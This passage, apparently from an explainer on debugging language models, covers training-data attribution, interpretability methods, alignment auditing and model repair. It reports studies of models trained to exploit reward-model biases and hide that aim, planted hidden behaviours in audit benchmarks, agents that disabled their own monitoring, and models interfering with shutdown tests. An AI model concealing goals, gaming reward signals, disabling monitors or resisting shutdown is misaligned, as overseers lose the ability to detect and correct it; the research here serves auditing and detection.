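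| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 minutes) | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.85 (19 minutes) | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled | 0.76 (28 seconds) | 0.64 (103 seconds) | 0.63 (170 seconds) |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 seconds) | 0.43 (7 minutes) | 0.40 (57 minutes) |

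The most accurate methods ran out of memory on the larger models, and the others were less accurate on them. Training also lasted only 16 updates on about 65,000 tokens, so results for a full training run could be quite different.

The same library can run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, though Liu and colleagues measured only speed and memory use at that size, not accuracy. On four chips, it scored about 5.6 passages per second, each 512 tokens long, against four test passages. At that rate, scoring 4.6 trillion tokens, roughly the training data of one open model, would take about 50 years. With 4,000 chips and perfect scaling, it would take less than three weeks, so a large company could do it for an important fault but not for every odd answer.

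Rough estimates can still be useful during training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on general instructions, although they wanted it to summarise conversations. At each step, they dropped the half of the examples whose gradients least matched that of a sample summary. Compared with training on every example, this improved the model's perplexity on held-out summaries from 6.31 to 5.11, but increased the time per step from 89 to 146 milliseconds.

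### Facts spread over many documents

A language model's training data may contain the same fact in dozens of documents. If any one of them would have been enough to teach the model that fact, removing a single document changes nothing, so the true influence of each is close to zero even though together they are the whole cause. A developer then has to find the whole group of documents to trace where the model learned the fact.

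Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well attribution methods trace what a model has learned to the documents that taught it. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning documents, so the researchers knew which documents taught each fact. If 50 documents taught a fact, they counted how many of them were among the method's 50 highest-ranked documents.

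TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when it appeared in 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added documents that had the same wording as the test question but were about an irrelevant function, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. BM25, a standard keyword search, did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

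The researchers traced the failures to how these methods score a document. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, but the methods average over every token in the document. The standard loss makes this worse because its slope contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. For a fact the model has learned well, p might be 0.99 and the factor 0.01. An unpredictable filler word with p = 0.1 has a factor of 0.9, so it can count 90 times as much as the fact.

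Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using a different loss, −log[p/(1 − p)], and then averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one experiment that had 50 documents per fact and included the misleading documents, the simplest method found 1% of the right documents. The new loss alone raised this to 35%, the ten-token average alone to 30%, and both together to 100%.

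The new loss also helped on an existing collection of real facts. The test was to remove the highest-ranked documents, retrain the model and measure how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method had found documents that mattered. With the most documents removed, the fall grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes.

A better choice of loss recovered evidence that had seemed to be missing, which answers part of the criticism. But every invented fact had a one-token answer. A tendency to deceive or flatter shows up over whole conversations and may not depend on a few identifiable words in the training data. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using document scores to trace emergent misalignment or settle copyright claims.

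Different methods can also identify different training documents as the source of a fault. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Retraining without the flagged data would settle such a dispute better, but outsiders seldom have the data or computing power to do it.

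### Searching the training text for matches

It takes much less computation to search the training data for passages that also appear in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The tool is fast because its developers sorted the data in advance. They listed every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. A program can find a phrase among the 4.6 trillion positions in about 42 comparisons by repeatedly halving the list. The tool then keeps the longest and most unusual matches and ranks the documents that contain them.

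The tool's developers point out that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. In one of their examples, the model correctly solved a problem from a mathematics exam, and the tool found one line of the model's working word for word in the training data. That line calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have memorised it or learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples.

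Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source.

A model's judgements, unlike facts or code, may have little matching text in the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its final decision.

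A text search could have found mentions of goblins in OpenAI's fine-tuning data, but not the reward that favoured them, because a reward is not a document. Influence estimates could get closer to the reward, because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own outputs, and the dattri-LLM library can record gradients for those outputs too. A developer could use these gradients to find the outputs that most strengthened a habit, but would still have to look up which reward scored those outputs highly.

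Having the records does not guarantee an explanation. For example, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for two cases of misconduct by its agents.

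## Looking inside the network for the cause

When a developer cannot find the cause of a fault in the training records, they can study what the model computes as it produces the faulty output. Interpretability researchers look for internal parts with a recognisable meaning and trace how those parts affect one another on a particular prompt. They then change a part and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They need this check because many different mechanisms could produce the same answer, so a plausible explanation may be wrong.

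### Finding parts with a meaning

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers contain the neurons, each of which multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream. Researchers can study a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most, or by working out which next words its output makes more likely.

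Looking at what activates a neuron can give a different impression from looking at how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, that responds to a prompt about password cracking and to one about the Gospels. These inputs suggest two unrelated roles, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the first prompt, the word refers to the program John the Ripper, and in the second, to the author of the fourth Gospel.

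For years, most researchers thought that a typical neuron really did respond to several unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its activity rather than its own neuron.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has a direction in the plane of the neurons' activations and the directions are 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activity measures 1 along its direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the first concept. This works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but each neuron responds to at least two of them, so its activation alone does not identify the concept.

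If researchers know which concept they are looking for, they can train a probe. They record the model's activity h on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit a simple classifier, often just w·h + b, to predict the label from h. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for concepts that nobody has labelled. It is a small network that turns the activity x into a much longer list of features and then rebuilds x from that list:

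f = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

Training makes the rebuilt x̂ close to x and penalises active features, so only a few are above zero at a time. For the two neurons in the example, an ideal SAE would have three features, one for each direction. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

An SAE never rebuilds the activity exactly, and the error can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Such a drop can look small on a plot of the loss. In DeepMind's scaling law, for example, cutting the computation for the 70-billion-weight model by a factor of 100 raises its loss by only about 0.25. The cause of the fault could be in what the SAE leaves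 out.

### From Dallas to Austin

Features become more useful for debugging once researchers know how they interact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced a way to map these interactions for a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The Dallas example in Amodei's essay comes from this second study, where the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

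The researchers first built a replacement model by training a variant of the SAE to reproduce what the MLP layers add to the residual stream, using 30 million features in place of the neurons. For the prompt they were studying, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added error terms to make up the difference between the two models. The replacement then gave the same output as the original, but nobody can interpret the error terms, and the method does not explain why the attention layers moved the information they did.

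Next, they calculated how strongly each active feature pushed the others and the final answer up or down. They removed the features and connections that had little effect, then manually grouped features with related meanings. The resulting graph has the following main route.

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
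3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

There is also a direct connection from the Dallas features to the Austin features. The model therefore uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also held for the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the name-a-capital features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model's completion was no longer a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the Texas step, because the swap would not be expected to produce California's capital if the model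 had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. The researchers held the early layers at fixed values while they changed a feature, which guarantees that the graph's predictions about direct effects within those layers come true. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even in these cases the method captures only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within an hour or two, although the follow-up tests can take longer.

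One success helps explain why a model makes things up. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found some evidence that the model invented a paper by a real author because recognising the name switched off the default refusal, even though the model did not know any of the author's papers. A developer could use this explanation to write better tests, for example by asking about authors whose names are well known but whose papers are not.

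Another example shows why the experiments are needed. Anthropic had trained a version of the model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the scoring biases had only a weak effect on this answer. Features for herbs and other unrelated recipe ingredients had a stronger effect, as if training had tied chocolate to recipes in general. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A developer who looked only for the strongest connections would have overlooked those features.

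Lindsey and colleagues warn against using the method to declare a model safe. They see a very significant chance that it would miss the relevant computation, so failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that the model has none.

### Searching for planted faults with explanations

Researchers can test whether explanations help people debug by planting a fault and asking people to find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) with image classifiers and attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a model's output. The faults included mislabeled training images, backgrounds that revealed the correct label, and layers reset to random weights.

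The maps could reveal that a model was relying on the background, but they did not conclusively identify the mislabelled training images. The study's human participants judged dog-breed classifiers from their predictions and attribution maps. They failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right, so ordinary test results were more useful to them than the explanations.

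The background fault was also easier to find than one in a real investigation, because the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation in cases where the user does not know which shortcut a model has learned: attribution maps, methods that measure a model's use of a named concept, and rankings of influential training examples. All three were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

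Such a map might expose a shortcut like the ink marks in the skin-cancer photographs, since a doctor would notice a highlighted pen stroke. But a map of a blurred image highlights the same objects and edges as a map of the sharp original, so the user has to guess that the blur matters.

These studies tested older methods on image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about circuit tracing. But with circuit tracing too, confirming a suspected cause is easier than finding one that nobody suspects.

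### The hidden-objective game

The soup model came from a larger test, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on invented documents describing dozens of biases in reward models, the systems that supply the reward signal in post-training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

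Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three of them had the weights and the training data and could use SAEs, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

The game shows that people with enough access can uncover a hidden objective, but not that they need interpretability to do it, because the teams that could look inside the model could also search its training data. The invented documents described the biases openly, so a good search could find them. A fairer comparison would have given one team only the weights and another only the data.

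Some simple methods also worked in a follow-up study by researchers who already knew the answer. The model did not reveal its secret when speaking as the assistant, but could do so when asked to write the user's side of the conversation. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model's features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even on unrelated subjects. An investigator without the training data could have noticed this and become suspicious.

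### Automated auditors

An audit by expert teams takes too much work to repeat for every new model, so researchers have built AI agents to do the audits. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent that could question the model and use interpretability tools. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. The separate investigations apparently found different pieces of evidence.

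*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more systematically. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily or opposing the regulation of AI. Direct questions do not reveal the behaviour. An investigator agent examines the models with different sets of tools, so the researchers can measure how much each tool helps.

The agent did best with tools that only question the model, particularly those in which a second model writes a wide variety of prompts. Tools that look inside the model helped in some cases but less overall. Several tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent succeed. An agent may fail to use a tool or to separate the useful part of its output from the noise.

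The difficulty of the audit also depended on how the developers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations, and additional training not to disclose it made the audit harder. Success on one set of planted faults is therefore uncertain evidence about others, and nobody knows which planted faults most resemble those that arise in normal development.

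Simpler methods have also explained a behavior that nobody had planted. In 2025, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down during a laboratory test, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind read the models' written reasoning and changed the prompt to say clearly that accepting shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The interference then stopped. Conflicting instructions were enough to explain the behavior, and the researchers found this without examining any features.

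So far, questioning a model or searching its training data has usually worked at least as well as looking inside it. Internal tools could still be more useful when a model conceals a behaviour well and the investigator cannot search its training data.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An interpretability method can also produce a convincing explanation where there is nothing to explain. In a well-known neuroscience demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the task. They had tested each of the scan's thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, someone who checks 100,000 features in a network, each with a 0.1% chance of a false positive, should expect about 100 to pass by luck.

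Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) that their own field has the same problem. They point out that attribution maps, probes, SAEs and even experiments that change part of a network can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that SAEs found similarly interpretable features in random and trained transformers, as measured by a standard automated score. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier found a related fault in some attribution methods, which ignored the weights in a network's higher layers. Resetting those layers ruined the classifier but left the attribution maps unchanged.

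These results make sense because even a random network passes on information about its input, so its activity differs between a sentence that mentions Paris and one that does not. An SAE can pick up that difference and yield a feature that a person would call "Paris". The feature is real, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence of how a trained model works, unless the same method fails to find it in an untrained one.

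The simplest control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Another is to shuffle the labels before training a probe. If a probe can fit random labels about as well as real ones, its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. For experiments that change part of a network, researchers can make equally large changes to randomly chosen parts, as Nadaf did when studying emergent misalignment.

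Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives. For the Dallas prompt, one alternative is that the model memorised the answer, and swapping Texas for California tests this. They also warn that several explanations may fit the data equally well, which is the interpretability version of underspecification. A researcher who stops at the first one may not notice the others.

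### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, reported that simple probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that were not in the training data. Because of these results, the team gave SAEs a lower priority.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. The team now wanted to choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage, measure its progress by experiment, and turn to complicated methods only when simple ones failed.

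This is sensible advice for a developer with a fault to fix. It also means the case for interpretability no longer depends on explaining a whole network, which Arpteg and colleagues doubted anyone could do. But a team working on known problems may be less likely to discover an unknown one. Lindsey and colleagues argue for exploring without a hypothesis because guessing the right one is often the hardest step, and they expect it to get harder as models become more capable.

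### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Some problems with SAEs arise because they replace the model's own parts with approximations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could use the original neurons instead.

The main test concerned grammar. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Each neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the two inputs, multiplied by the effect per unit of a small change in that activation on the model's preference. If a neuron's activation is 2 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and each unit raises the preference for "are" by 0.4, the neuron scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit.

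To check a circuit, Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured the preference that remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and "none" means that every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for "none" and 3.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should remove the model's preference for the right verb.

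About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons at each token came close to a perfect result on both tests, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons used the output of a whole MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons, and this is partly why they favoured SAEs. Using individual neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs.

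Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama. They found small groups of neurons that handle single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. A developer can therefore do at least some circuit tracing without training a replacement model or dealing with error terms that nobody can interpret.

### Are neural networks already clean?

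In October 2026 the argument for neurons reached a much wider audience. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, contends that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped to produce. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now writes that no later part of the network uses that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also explains the neuron for cats and cars more simply, saying that it responds to a V shape common to both.

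The essay attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these responses were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained the old image network with later improvements to its architecture. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved version.

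Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7% more have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used different methods on a different model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how many weak activations a researcher counts and what qualifies as one job.

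In November, Goodfire followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a version of Qwen that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does and tested the descriptions in several ways.

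- Another model used the description to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations predicted from the description could stand in for the real ones when those were strong. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that the researchers could restore.
- An AI system used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

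The last two tests are the most convincing, because a vague description would probably fail them. The 95% figure is less impressive, since random text is seldom related to a neuron's subject. Distinguishing a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would be a harder test of a Colorado neuron.

Shone and Dunlap's November study for Anthropic supports part of the argument with a different method. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were also spread across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

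### What the critics dispute

The strongest objections concern how much of a model anyone would understand even if most of its neurons were readable. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and that he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

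Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible, because Hilton's is about the network's whole computation and Cammarata's is about the jobs of single neurons. A developer could know what every neuron responds to and still not know why a particular combination of them produced a wrong answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is still an open question, and that the finding is not a full solution.

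Measurements from other models show how large the combinations can be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be explained, that would be more than 8,000 neurons per token. Goodfire's own count left out a group of neurons that is always switched on, and including that group raises the share kept from about 8% to about 18%.

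Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they asked a narrower question than inneratom-ai did. They set the other neurons to their averages over similar sentences, which preserves everything those sentences have in common, and looked only at the choice between two verb forms. inneratom-ai switched the other neurons off and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. The narrower question is often the right one for debugging, because a developer can find out why a model chose one answer over another without explaining how the model produces English in general.

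Superposition may also occur in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the stream, where there is more need to compress information, but thinks that having it everywhere would cause too much interference. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 459,000 neurons all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so most of their outputs have to overlap. If Linsefors is right, researchers could interpret single neurons fairly easily but would still struggle to work out what later layers use from the combined outputs.

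testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of purpose. Researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour, and perhaps to anticipate it before it appears in use. Descriptions that predict a neuron's activity on ordinary text do not establish that they will hold for the strange inputs on which a model is most likely to fail.

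Researchers have run some early tests of whether neurons help with practical problems. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons chosen from their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no labels or training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had planted in open-weight models. Comparing each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original narrowed the search to what fine-tuning had changed. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which developers usually have if the fault began in fine-tuning but not if it formed during initial training.

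## Repairing one behaviour without changing others

Once developers know what causes a fault, they still have to fix it without breaking anything else. If a programmer typed £500 instead of £50 in the online shop's delivery function, correcting that number fixes the fault, and the functions for tax and payment work as before. A trained model rarely has a number that controls only the fault, because the weights that produce the bad answer also help to produce many good ones.

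### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem from experience at Google. It calls the cause entanglement and sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, training may give every other input a different weight. Adding or removing an input, choosing different data or adjusting a training setting can have the same effect. Inside a network, entanglement means that behaviours share internal parts, so changing one behaviour tends to change others. In the earlier two-weight model, for example, training on the input (1, 1) also changed the output for (1, 0).

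Correcting a faulty model's output with a second model can also cause trouble. Suppose a model overestimates house prices by £10,000, and a team trains a second model that learns to subtract £10,000. If another team later fixes the first model, the final estimates become £10,000 too low. Sculley and colleagues call a stack of such corrections a correction cascade, and warn that it can reach a point where improving any one part makes the whole system worse.

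They offer engineering experience rather than measurements, and many of their examples concern the software around a model. But the rule helps explain why repairs take so much work. In *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2022) point out that fixing a model afterwards may be resource-intensive whatever caused the fault, because retraining a modern model takes a lot of time and computation.

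### Better averages, new failures

In software engineering, a regression is a case that worked before an update and fails after it. For a model, researchers count negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Questions that change from wrong to right are positive flips. Accuracy rises whenever positive flips outnumber negative ones, so higher accuracy can hide many new failures.

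*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counted the flips between successive versions of open-weight models. The table shows the results for the update from Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) to Qwen3 (8 billion weights).

| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old model correct | New model wrong on these |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
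| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +4.5 | 147 | 61 (41.5%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 125 | 15 (12.0%) |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |

MMLU-Pro had 3,000 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points means about 63 more correct answers. The new model got 365 questions wrong that the old model had got right, so it must have corrected about 428 of the old model's wrong answers. Someone who relied on the old model for one of those 365 questions would have found the new model worse.

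Some of these losses are probably lucky guesses that the new model did not repeat. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would get about 112 of its 448 questions right, and the old model got only 147. Guessing cannot explain the programming failures, because a program has to pass its tests. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without working through them first, and models that reason before answering might lose correct answers at a different rate.

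A small change in the model can cause a flip. If the old model gave the right option a probability of 0.41 and a wrong one 0.39, a shift of 0.02 from the first to the second is enough. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) identifies such small margins as a source of negative flips in image classifiers. Similarly, Sheng and Lu found that on MMLU-Pro the old model had usually been less confident about the answers that flipped. On the programming tests, however, the old model's confidence was often little better than chance at predicting which answers would fail, and no other signal they tried worked across all tasks and updates.

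Developers can reduce negative flips (errors on inputs the old model got right) by training an update for consistency with the old model. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) added a small set of weights to an updated model and trained them so that the resulting model imitated the new version where its own prediction was right and the old version where it was wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. However, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, protecting the categories an image classifier already recognises can make it learn new ones less well.

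Another option is to keep the old model and send it the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu did this with 10% of requests. In one update of Google's Gemma, it recovered 29% of the negative flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In a Qwen update, it recovered 27% of the flips on GSM8K but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

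### The repairs developers use

*A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared published debugging methods with the problems developers report. Research had not addressed 70.3% of the problems developers raised in interviews. Difficulty in understanding models and training is only part of what makes repair hard. It was one of the most common challenges, but so were frameworks that are hard to use and data that needs specialist processing.

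Developers of language models choose among several kinds of repair. The times in this table are rough and depend on model size.

| Repair | Time needed | What it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Minutes to hours | Conversations that include the instruction | Can change other answers in those conversations |
| Output filter | Hours to days | Faults the filter recognises | Blocks some good answers |
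| Direct edit of the weights | Seconds to minutes per fact | The edited question and some rewordings | Leaks into other answers, especially after many edits |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | Often more than the training examples cover | Regressions and unexpected changes in behaviour |
| Retraining from the start | Weeks to months | Potentially everything | A different model with regressions of its own |

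A prompt instruction, like the one OpenAI used to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, is quick to add and easy to remove, but it leaves the habit in the weights. A company can also restore the previous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it then loses the update's improvements.

An output filter has side effects that are easier to measure. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds a veto to a model that answers questions about images. The veto can replace an answer with a refusal but not with a different answer, so it can't correct mistakes. Its developers set the threshold by counting how many correct answers it would block on held-out images. From that count, they know roughly how many correct answers the repair will block.

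Fine-tuning can change a behaviour, but developers have to decide which situations the change should cover. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer when a user objects without offering a reason, but a good model should still give up a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures these two kinds of answer change separately and warns that training a model against the first can make it worse at the second. A test that counted only how often the model kept its answer would score that decline as an improvement.

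### How a weight edit works

Direct editing is the repair that most resembles correcting a line of code. Researchers developed it mainly to update facts, such as the name of a new prime minister. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes the usual procedure, locate-then-edit. The editor first looks for a layer whose computation helps the model recall the old fact. It then works out what that layer would have to output for the model to give the new answer, and changes the layer's weights to produce that output.

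The best-known methods, ROME and its successor MEMIT, edit MLP layers. They treat one of a layer's weight matrices, W, as a store of facts. The internal activity for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower is a list of numbers k, called the key. Multiplying it by W gives another list, the value, which pushes the model towards an answer. To make the key k return a new value v, the simplest edit replaces W with

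W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the desired change in the output for k, and kᵀk is the key's inner product with itself. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

The trouble comes from other keys that pass through the same matrix. For a second key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀq)/(kᵀk)

If q's overlap with k, kᵀq, is 0.3 of kᵀk, the output for q changes by 30% as much as the output for k. Let W be the single row (2, 5), k be (1, 0) and q be (0.3, 0.95). The matrix returns 2 for k and 5.35 for q. To make it return 12 for k, the edit changes W to (12, 5), which also raises the output for q to 8.35. The intended change of 10 in the output for k therefore causes an unintended change of 3 in the output for q. The output for a key with no overlap, such as (0, 1), would not change.

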